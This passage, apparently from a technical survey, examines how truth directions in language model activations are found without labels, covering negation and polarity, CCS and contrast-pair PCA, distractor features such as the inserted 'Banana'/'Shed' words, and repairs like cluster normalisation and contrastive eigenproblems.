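The two values are always equal in the affirmative column, so a probe trained on that column alone cannot distinguish them. This is called aliasing. The table below gives the probe's scores for three choices of g, its weight on the first value, and h, its weight on the second.

| Weights | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated |
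|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, h = 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| g = 1, h = 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 1, h = 2 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

All three probes classify affirmative statements perfectly. On negated statements, one is right every time, one cannot separate true from false, and one is wrong every time.

Which of these an experimenter gets depends on how strongly the model represents each direction. A simple way to find a truth direction is to subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. On affirmative statements this gives 2(t_G + t_P). The score of a negated statement along that direction, after subtracting μ, is

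2τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is the longer vector, the probe reverses on negated statements. If the vectors are equally long, it separates nothing.

Bürger and colleagues used least squares, with labels for truth and polarity, to estimate both vectors from layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they tested each vector on a topic left out of training, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P classified affirmative statements well but got almost all the negated ones wrong. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones. They found the same two-direction structure in the Llama-3-8B base model, LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct.

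Principal component analysis supported the finding of two truth-related directions. For affirmative statements, a single component explained about 60% of the truth-related variation. When the researchers included negated statements, it took two components to explain a little over 60%, and these lay close to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 (1 would mean identical directions). A probe can also use information outside these two directions. After the researchers removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it did not generalize to other topics.

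Some opposites don't involve polarity. Numerical comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along t_G but not along t_P. Replacing "smaller" with "larger" would thus give a pair without the polarity complication, and exactly one statement in the pair is true when the two numbers differ.

### What the formula implies for each kind of pair

Inserting "not" changes the sign of τ but not of τp, so the t_G parts of the two activations are opposite and the t_P parts are identical. A probe along t_P would give a statement and its negation the same score, which breaks negation consistency. Contrast-pair PCA uses only the difference between the two activations, in which the t_P parts cancel. Negation pairs therefore rule out the polarity-sensitive direction, but they also introduce the constant effect of "not", which mean subtraction must remove.

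Pairs of rival answers in affirmative sentences have the opposite strengths to negation pairs. Their differences contain no constant effect of "not", but τ and τp reverse together, so the activations differ by ±2(t_G + t_P). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* takes the dominant direction of such differences in 14 models and calls it the truth axis. An axis found this way mixes t_G and t_P if both are present at the chosen layer.

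We can combine the two kinds of pair. Suppose we have the sentences "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", and the same two sentences about Lisbon. For each city, we subtract the activation for the "is not" sentence from the activation for the "is" sentence. We then subtract Lisbon's difference from Madrid's. According to the formula, the effect of "not" and the t_P parts both cancel, which leaves 4t_G if Madrid is the capital and −4t_G if Lisbon is. This needs no labels, but it does need a guarantee that one of the two rival answers is right, because the result is zero if neither is.

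CCS can do fairly well with pairs made by inserting "not". Bürger and colleagues trained it on affirmative statements paired with their negations and tested it on a topic left out of training. Its accuracy averaged 82.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 94.5%, and their method, which learns t_G from labels and adjusts the threshold for polarity, reached 93.9%.

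### The earlier failures under negation

A year earlier, in 2023, the results had looked much worse. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, to repeat a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on labelled affirmative statements and obtained good accuracy on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on statements with "not" inserted. The table gives accuracies in per cent for scientific facts. The last column is for probes also trained on the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

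| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with extended training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. Accuracy on negated statements about companies was similar, between 43% and 56%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. The polarity-sensitive direction fits this description and also explains why some accuracies fell below 50%.

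Their CCS probes failed for a different reason. These probes were trained on both polarities, and the polarity-sensitive direction would have violated the consistency rule. Most of them tracked polarity itself. At the last layer, a probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. At layer 52 the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so the probe there reached a low loss some other way, but its accuracy was still 50%.

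The researchers had subtracted the means, which should have hidden the polarity, and divided by the standard deviations. A linear probe could hardly have produced the result, because once the two groups have the same mean activation, their average score before the sigmoid must also be the same. The published figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can detect other differences between the groups, such as how widely their activations spread. This may not fully explain the result, since the researchers reported similar outcomes across the designs they tried.

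It is also unclear why CCS worked so much better a year later on statements of the same type. The two studies used different models. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine layers, while Bürger and colleagues used a layer in the first half of the network.

### Differences between models

Bao and colleagues suspected that the failures came from the language models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one a small neural network, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements, one topic at a time. The topics were animal classes, city locations, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries and Spanish translations. The probes succeeded more often on more capable models.

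| Model | Topics with success, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onward, the four probes hardly differed. Bao and colleagues took this as evidence that the model matters more than the design of the probe. To check that the probes were not creating a truth direction themselves, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements of the same kind, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

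A probe counted as successful if its AUROC on negated statements exceeded 0.5, the level of chance, so even 0.51 was a success. The count of topics also treats two different kinds of failure alike. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe found nothing useful in the negated statements, while one near 0 would mean that it separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

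The result bears on whether to correct for polarity at all. Bao and colleagues left out the method of Bürger and colleagues partly because they expected the affirmative and general truth directions to converge as models improve. If the directions do converge, the polarity problem would shrink in larger models. But their evidence comes from a single layer per model, and the choice of layer matters a great deal.

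### Differences between layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate labelled probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France", and the negated test statements had the form "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, the probes handled negated statements well.

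They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explained.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers onward | Declines | Dominates |

These shares correspond roughly to the squared lengths |t_P|² and |t_G|², so the formula for the affirmative-only probe predicts reversal at layer 7, little or no separation at layer 12 and correct answers in later layers. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a closely related model, and their affirmative-only classifier failed to separate negated statements there. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When the two squared lengths are nearly equal, small differences between topics could determine whether a probe succeeds, which may be why their probe succeeded on four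 topics and failed on two.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They also say that early probes mainly capture polarity, but this is a little imprecise. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would score at chance on a test set where every sentence does, so an AUROC near 0 requires information about the facts. A more natural reading is that the early layers already represent whether Paris and France belong together, and the model combines this with the "not" only later.

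At layer 7, the probe is nearly perfect on affirmative statements but fails on negated ones, so an experimenter who tested only affirmative statements would miss the failure. Choosing a later layer helps in this model but not in every model, since the labelled probes on LLaMA 30b failed in its last nine layers. Bao and colleagues' account suggests that this older model may never have reached the later stage. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they don't know whether larger ones behave the same way.

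### Polarity-aware CCS

The layer-by-layer studies used probes trained on labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, examined CCS itself in every layer of 16 models, from BERT to 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each of their pairs had a harmful statement, usually a stereotype, and a safe one that opposed it, rather than factual claims.

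They appended "Yes" and "No" to both statements, trained CCS on the resulting texts and compared its four outputs. Let a and b be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and c and d those for the harmful statement with "Yes" and "No". The contradiction index is

CI = ac + bd

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second measure, polar consistency, is

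PC = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²]

with a minus sign in front if "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences between the two statements. Its best value is zero, when accepting one statement matches rejecting the other. With a = 0.92, b = 0.08, c = 0.11 and d = 0.89, the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is about 0.001.

Neither polar consistency nor the contradiction index is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect polar consistency score of 0, and only its contradiction index of 0.5 shows that it doesn't distinguish between statements. In the larger models, layers where CCS separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41. This is not far below 0.5, so even these layers were far from representing the statements as clean opposites.

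One set of 625 pairs used "not" to make the contrast, and another of 622 pairs also included freely reworded opposites. In the first set, 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe that detected only that word would be about 53% accurate. This balance improves on data in which every original statement is affirmative.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles." In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The "not" pairs differed from the set with reworded opposites by only 0.03 and 0.07 on these measures. Models that had not separated the statements well before the replacement showed no such loss. The main comparison covered only layers with at least 62.5% accuracy. The researchers conclude that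 the probes respond to meaningful polarity and not to surface patterns.

The control supports a weaker conclusion. It removes both the word "not" and its meaning, so it cannot show which one the probe used. It also leaves the labels unchanged, so the sentence about leadership is still labeled harmful even though it no longer expresses the stereotype without its "not". Any probe that follows the sentence's meaning should therefore lose accuracy. A version of DeBERTa trained to detect hate speech was an exception. It separated the statements well and stayed fairly stable when the marker replaced "not", but it may have been responding to the statements' subject and tone.

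Many of the "not" pairs aren't strict negations either. The safe counterpart of "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is "Women excel in leadership roles", but people can be suited to a role without excelling in it. Others express value judgements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability." The study shows how CCS behaves when polarity and harmfulness are nearly independent, but it can't show whether the probe found factual truth.

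### How current models handle "not"

Negation pairs are useful only if the model takes the "not" into account, and newer models still often fail to. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

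These questions don't form contradictory pairs, because the negated version has countless right answers. Producing an answer also doesn't require the same processing as judging a finished statement. The errors are still a concern, because the six open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If something similar happens when a model processes a statement, inserting "not" could have the least effect for the facts in which the model is most confident.

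Yoon and colleagues also traced the effect of "not" inside four of the models. In Gemma 3-12B, it changed the activation at the last token of the prompt in much the same way from one question to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change at layer 22. Subtracting this mean change from the activation restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Later components suppressed the original answer and promoted an alternative, and when the suppression was too weak, the model repeated the original answer. Mean subtraction removes a shared change of this kind, but it cannot correct for differences between questions in whether the suppression succeeds.

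### Whether a claim and its complement sum to one

The consistency rule assumes that a model's probabilities for a claim and its complement sum to one. Imel and Qi tested this on probabilities written out by three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B). In each request, the model played a participant who has a prior probability and sees the probabilities other participants report. They then made a second version of the request, replacing the claim with its complement and every probability p with 1 − p. Both versions contain the same information, so the model's two answers should sum to one.

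Qwen's answers for a claim and its negation should sum to one, but they averaged 1.18 over 2,304 requests from a simulated social network. On 48 real claims that fact-checkers had examined, the average was 1.19. It was 1.35 for the claims they had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. The average for refuted claims is close to one because sums above and below one cancelled out. Individual pairs were off by 0.29 on average.

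Some of these failures could come from imperfect negations, since the researchers had written the complements of the real claims themselves. They therefore built 24 small situations with exactly two outcomes, such as the box with a red or blue token, a switch that is on or off, or a number that is odd or even. All three models failed on these too. The researchers also reworded each claim without changing its meaning and measured how much the answer changed. The discrepancy between complements was two to ten times as large as the change from rewording.

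The word "not" cannot be the main cause of the discrepancy, because both descriptions in these pairs were affirmative. When Imel and Qi replaced the second description with an explicit negation, such as "is not red" for "is blue", the discrepancy grew for Qwen and Llama but shrank for Gemma. The discrepancy remained after averaging 80 answers to each request, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain it either. When the prompt included a record of the actual outcome, about three-quarters of the pairs from Qwen and Llama summed to exactly one, but Gemma became less consistent.

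These results concern the models' outputs, and the study used no probes. A model's activations might contain a consistent signal that its written numbers do not reflect, or they might be inconsistent too. The prompts also included other people's opinions, which can influence an answer in ways that a bare statement would not.

If the activations share the pattern, a probe that exactly reproduced the model's judgement would have some consistency loss. For a pair that sums to 1.18, the loss is 0.18², or about 0.03, which the confidence loss can easily outweigh. For a sum of 1.35, it is about 0.12. A rule that forced the sum to be exactly one would exclude such a probe, whereas paraphrase invariance would exclude less of these models' actual output.

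Imel and Qi also tried a repair with the same form as the CCS prediction. If q₀ is the answer for the claim and q₁ the answer for its complement, the repaired answer is ½(q₀ + 1 − q₁). For a fixed pair, this makes the answers consistent by construction and cannot increase the squared error averaged over the two wordings, but it may not improve on the better wording. When they fed the repaired answers back into a simulation for five rounds, the final error was lower than with the better original wording only for Gemma.

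## How prominent features displace truth

Even when exactly one text in every pair is true, a probe trained without labels can learn something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved in their first theorem that the CCS loss permits this. They then tested whether it happens in practice by adding a meaningless feature to a set of film reviews.

### The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment

The reviews came from IMDb, and each was either positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues made two texts from each review by placing it in a prompt that ended "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", then adding "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other. For the modified dataset, they also added the same unrelated word to the end of both texts, using "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

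They ran the texts through Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, and read the last-token activations at layer 30 of 80. They compared CCS, contrast-pair PCA and k-means, which sorts the activation differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run. They scored each probe on how well it predicted the sentiment and how well it predicted the inserted word.

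All three methods predicted sentiment well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy on sentiment to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead predicted the inserted word with high accuracy. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, split into two groups, and in a substantial number of runs the probe identified the word 100% of the time.

The activations still contained the sentiment, and logistic regression with labels continued to work well. In a plot of the top three principal components, the reviews grouped mainly by the inserted word and less clearly by sentiment.

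On DBpedia, where the task is to pick a text's topic from two choices, the order was reversed, with the correct choice varying along the first principal component and the inserted word along the second. PCA and k-means identified the correct choice well, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the word. This supports the view that these methods find whichever feature is more prominent. The inserted word affected results less on T5-FLAN-XXL, an older Google model trained to follow instructions, than on Chinchilla, but CCS runs on T5-FLAN-XXL still split between the correct choice and the word.

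The design made the word unusually prominent by placing it at the last token, where the researchers read the activations. They acknowledged that real data was unlikely to contain such a feature. However, less artificial features can have the same effect in a newer model. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post by Canavan and colleagues about their study, describes tests with Llama 3.1 8B on political claims and online comments. Each text had two properties that a probe could predict, and the prompt clearly specified one of them. Most methods found the claims' political leaning and the comments' toxicity even when the prompt specified the other property. In a dataset that mixed mathematics with political questions, some methods learned to distinguish the two subjects.

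### How the word survives mean subtraction

The inserted word is the same in both texts of a pair, so it seems that it should cancel. To see why it doesn't, let ℓ be +1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A text is true when its label matches the review, which means that ℓs = +1. Suppose the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one of these numbers or by a product of two:

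φ = m + ℓL + sS + wW + ℓsT + ℓwK

T is the truth direction, and K represents the combination of label and word. The table follows each part through the two subtractions.

| Part | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | m | m | 0 | 0 |
| Label | L | −L | 2L | 0 |
| Sentiment of the review | sS | sS | 0 | 0 |
| Inserted word | wW | wW | 0 | 0 |
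| Truth | sT | −sT | 2sT | 2sT |
| Label combined with word | wK | −wK | 2wK | 2wK |

Subtracting within the pair cancels the sentiment and the word. The label's contribution, 2L, is the same for every pair, so subtracting the mean removes it. The last two parts change sign from pair to pair and average to zero in a balanced dataset, so the mean subtraction leaves them alone. What remains is

d = 2sT + 2wK

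Since s and w are independent, the variance of d along a direction u of length one is

4(u·T)² + 4(u·K)²

If T and K are perpendicular, the largest variance is the greater of 4|T|² and 4|K|². If T has length 1 and K has length 3, the variances are 4 and 36, so the top component lies along K and PCA sorts the reviews by the inserted word. This sorting matches sentiment half the time, because the word was chosen at random.

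The probe can switch abruptly from tracking truth to tracking the word. Suppose T and K are not quite perpendicular, so that the top component includes some truth and a pair's score is 0.5s + 6w. The score always has the same sign as w, so truth contributes to the score but never changes the answer.

CCS can use K too. If K is perpendicular to the other vectors, the two texts of a pair have opposite scores along it, w|K|² and −w|K|², so the probe's outputs sum to one. The outputs also sum to one along the truth direction. CCS can compensate for a weaker feature by giving it larger weights, so both directions can bring the loss close to zero. This may be why the outcome depended on the starting weights.

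### Whether models represent such combinations

The derivation assumes the model has a vector K. The product ℓw corresponds to an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. A linear probe can't compute an XOR by adding a score for the label to a score for the word, so the model must already represent the combination. It is hard to see why a model would need to represent whether "positive" occurs together with "Banana".

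In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to show that models don't represent such XORs, but found that they do. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of affirmative and negated statements about cities and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. This held even after Marks subtracted each group's mean from the affirmative and negated statements separately, as CCS does with its labels.

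Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach just by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present. The near-perfect result therefore depended on what the model had learned. A commenter on the post tried a similar XOR with Amazon reviews and a different model and also got at most 75%, so the result may not hold everywhere.

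Commenters offered two explanations. A model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can detect this difference if it is systematic. Or the model may represent the combination because it is useful. For example, an XOR with "not" helps in working out the effect of a negation. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, expected both explanations to be partly right. Shah also expected combinations to be less prominent than the basic features they combine, unless the combinations are especially useful.

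A small artificial network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) fits this expectation. A linear probe could read both a single input and the XOR of two inputs from its neurons, but the weights for the XOR were about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe trained with labels would tend to find the single input.

This protects CCS less. Mean subtraction removes the label, which is a basic feature, and leaves only its combinations with other features. Truth, meaning whether the label is correct, is one of these combinations, as Shah noted. CCS therefore works if the model represents truth more strongly than the other combinations. That is plausible for ordinary text, because judging whether a word fits helps a model predict text, but researchers have to check it for each dataset.

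### Why PCA and CCS behave alike

Contrast-pair PCA has no consistency loss, yet inserting the word made it fail in the same way as CCS. The two methods also perform similarly when they work. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's 2023 observation that PCA was roughly 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. They took this as a sign that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important. The ratio makes the methods look somewhat closer than they are, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy.

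PCA comes this close partly because, when applied to differences, it contains a consistency rule of its own. The research group EleutherAI showed this in 2024 with a standard identity. For a given direction, let A be the score of the "Yes" text and B the score of the "No" text, with means a and b. PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance of A − B, which is

Var(A − B) = E[((A − a) − (B − b))²]

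Multiplying out the square gives

Var(A − B) = E[(A − a)²] + E[(B − b)²] − 2E[(A − a)(B − b)]

and therefore

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The two variances are large when scores lie far from their means, which resembles the confidence loss. The covariance is negative when one text in a pair tends to score high and the other low, as negation consistency requires, and subtracting a negative covariance increases the total. PCA favours both prominence and negation consistency, but it adds them together, so enough prominence can make up for a lack of negation consistency.

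CCS tends to find prominent directions. Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss causes this, based partly on an experiment with Llama-2-7b and the IMDb reviews. When they trained probes with the confidence loss alone, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. With the consistency loss alone, the directions had almost no similarity to the top components.

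Farquhar and colleagues also compared the two methods' answers. If CCS is right with probability a and PCA with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the formula gives an expected agreement of 62%. The observed agreement was higher than expected in every case they tested. Some of the excess could come from questions that the model itself gets wrong, since both methods would then make the same mistake even if they used different directions.

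PCA and CCS don't always agree, though. Schouten and Bloem tested both on activations at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, PCA matched CCS on number comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews. At the full stop, the median accuracy of CCS was between 92% and 98% on these datasets, but PCA fell to between 51% and 56%. PCA had still found the truth direction, but not as its first component. The second component classified the cities with 97% accuracy and the reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified the comparisons with 94%. The consistency loss can therefore matter a good deal when the most prominent variation does not reverse within pairs.

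### Normalising within clusters

If the combination of label and word causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it before training. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) does this by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately.

They first average the two activations in each pair. In the formula above, everything that depends on the label cancels, leaving

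½(φ⁺ + φ⁻) = m + sS + wW

HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance, then groups these averages. If the inserted word is prominent, the groups should match it. Within the "Banana" group, w is always +1, so the difference within each pair is 2L + 2sT + 2K. The group's mean is 2L + 2K, and subtracting it leaves only the truth part, 2sT. In the "Shed" group, the mean is 2L − 2K, and subtracting it also leaves 2sT. Laurito and colleagues subtract the group means separately for the "positive" and "negative" texts and also divide by each group's standard deviations.

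They repeated the inserted-word experiment with Mistral-7B, using pairs of random words. For each setting, they trained 50 probes on 70% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. They applied only the ordinary normalisation to the test activations, because a useful probe should also work on new data that doesn't belong to any training cluster. The table gives the average accuracy on sentiment.

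| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Cluster normalisation usually helped in five other small models too, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

The method recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it relies on the clusters following the rival feature rather than the correct answer. The average of a pair also contains sS, the sentiment of the review. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, s would be constant within each group, and subtracting the group's mean would delete the truth part and keep the inserted word. Laurito and colleagues list a closely related limitation, which is that their method assumes the pair averages contain no information about the knowledge it is meant to find. This assumption seemed to hold in practice but needs more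 study.

Some combinations of features survive even when the clusters are right. A model might represent the product of truth and the inserted word, ℓsw. This product equals truth in the "Banana" group and the reverse of truth in the "Shed" group, so it averages to zero in both. A probe that followed it would be right about every "Banana" review and wrong about every "Shed" review. The method also did not reduce differences between prompt templates.

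### Contrastive eigenproblems

In 2025 Schouten and Bloem proposed changing the objective instead of the data. Along a good direction, the scores A and B of a pair should add up to nearly zero. But the sum is also small along any direction where the activations barely vary, so they look for directions where the sum varies little relative to the scores themselves. They call this relative contrast consistency.

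They have two ways of measuring it. The difference form subtracts the variance of the sum from the variances of the two scores:

Var(A) + Var(B) − Var(A + B) = −2Cov(A, B)

This keeps the consistency part of the PCA objective and drops the two variances. The ratio form minimises

Var(A + B) / (Var(A) + Var(B))

Both are eigenvalue problems, which standard software solves exactly. The solution is a full set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how consistent it is. There is no random starting point, so the result doesn't vary between seeds.

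To see how the objectives differ, suppose A and B have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ. PCA maximises 2v(1 − ρ), the difference form maximises −2vρ, and the ratio form minimises 1 + ρ.

| Direction | v | ρ | PCA (high is better) | Difference form (high is better) | Ratio form (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prominent variation that does not reverse | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 1.5 |
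| Label combined with inserted word | 9 | −1 | 36 | 18 | 0 |

PCA ranks the second direction above truth, while both new objectives rule it out. This fits the results at the full stop. The next table shows these results as percentage accuracies for Llama-2-7b. The CCS column gives the median of 30 runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Dataset | CCS | PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
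|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| City locations | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDb reviews | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 | 56 |

The new objectives match CCS on datasets where it is reliable and fall within its range of results on the others. They remove the dependence on luck, but the difficult datasets are still hard.

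Unlike Schouten and Bloem's results, EleutherAI's experiments favored keeping the variance part of the PCA objective and dropping negation consistency. The group used models trained to make systematic errors in some contexts and tested whether probes trained in truthful contexts still worked there. Averaged over all layers, the best settings, which used only variance, had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for an equal mix of the two parts. EleutherAI described all the effects as small. The two results don't directly conflict, because EleutherAI's test was much harder. Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of data at one layer. Neither result establishes that one part is better in general.

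Neither form solves the inserted-word problem. The combination of label and word reverses perfectly within each pair, so the difference form ranks it above truth, 18 to 2. The ratio form rates the two equally in the example only because the example has no noise. If each score also has independent noise with a variance of 1, the ratio becomes 1/(v + 1), which is 0.5 for truth and 0.1 for the combination. The ratio form then also favors the combination, because noise affects the more prominent feature less.

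The eigenvalue approach has the advantage of keeping the other directions available. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer in size for the datasets where CCS was unreliable. These included the cause-and-effect questions, where the first direction tracked sentiment and the second tracked the correct answer. They also applied the difference form to four versions of each city statement, affirmative and negated, each with the right and the wrong country. The first three directions separated the statements by truth, by the truth of the claim without its "not", and by whether they were negated. An experimenter still needs labels or some other test to identify what each direction represents.

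The table compares what the two repairs can do about different rivals, according to the formulas above.

| Rival feature | Cluster normalisation | Contrastive eigenproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Label combined with an inserted word | Removes it if the clusters follow the word | Keep it as a separate direction |
| Label combined with a gradual property, such as review length | Removes part of it at best | Keep it as a separate direction |
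| Prominent variation that does not reverse within pairs | Removes it only where it forms clusters | Rank it below truth |
| Difference in tone between the two answers | Removes it only if the clusters follow which answer is more pleasant | Keep it, possibly ranked first |
| Any feature that matches truth on all the training data | Cannot separate it from truth | Cannot separate it from truth |

The last row would apply if "Banana" had followed every positive review and "Shed" every negative one. Then w would equal s in every pair, and the difference would be 2s(T + K). Clustering by the word would delete truth as well, and an eigenvalue method would find the single direction T + K. The experimenter would have to change the word while leaving the review alone to separate truth from the word.

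## Paraphrases

Paraphrasing changes a statement's wording but not its claim, so it can separate truth from features of wording. A paraphrase of a statement is a text that is true in exactly the same circumstances. It can differ from the original in tone, as "My uncle kicked the bucket" differs from "My uncle died". "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" are not paraphrases, even though they share a topic and a tone.

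The definition needs one restriction. "Seven is a prime number" and "A triangle has three sides" are both true in all circumstances, so they would count as paraphrases. We can require that a reader who understands both sentences can tell that they have the same truth value without knowing what it is. This also excludes "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", which agree only because Twain was Clemens's pen name. A model that has learned only one of the names may be able to evaluate only one of the sentences. With this restriction, the method still needs no labels, because people can write the paraphrases without knowing the facts.

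### Which rewordings preserve truth

The table tests the definition on five kinds of edit.

| Edit | Original | Reworded | Paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | The doctor bought a car | The physician purchased a car | Yes |
| Word substitution | The doctor bought a car | The surgeon bought a car | No, not all doctors are surgeons |
| Active to passive | Fleming discovered penicillin | Penicillin was discovered by Fleming | Yes |
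| Active to passive | Everyone here speaks two languages | Two languages are spoken by everyone here | Not reliably, the second can mean the same two languages |
| Translation | Cats are mammals | Les chats sont des mammifères | Yes |
| Translation | Earth has eight billion inhabitants | La Terre a huit billions d'habitants | No, a French "billion" is a million million |
| Quantifier | Not all birds can fly | Some birds cannot fly | Yes |
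| Quantifier | Birds can fly | All birds can fly | No, penguins cannot |
| Implication | Ana is poor but honest | Ana is poor and honest | Yes |
| Implication | Some of the students passed | Some or all of the students passed | Yes, if "some" allows for "all" |

An edit that is safe for one statement can fail for another. "Every cat is a mammal" is a good paraphrase of "Cats are mammals" because there are no exceptions, but the same edit makes the statement about birds false. Software that applies an edit to a whole dataset will produce some pairs in which one statement is true and the other is false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is hard to automate rewordings that preserve the meaning but are unusual enough to test a model.

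The two rows on implication need different handling. "But" suggests that honesty is surprising in a poor person, yet the sentence doesn't state this, so a truth probe should ignore the change to "and". "Some" is harder because, if every student passed, "Some of the students passed" is literally true but misleading, and people disagree about whether to call it true. A model may reasonably score it lower than the reworded version. If it does, forcing the scores to match would push the probe away from the model's judgement.

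### The four terms of VINC-S

VINC, from the software package by Laurito and colleagues, extends contrast-pair PCA. It combines variance, invariance and negative covariance, and needs no labels. Its successor, VINC-S, from a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere, adds supervision.

Take n statements and write each in k wordings, every one paired with its negation. The k wordings of a statement form a group. Let φ⁺ᵢⱼ be the activation for wording j of statement i, and φ⁻ᵢⱼ the activation for its negation. The group averages are

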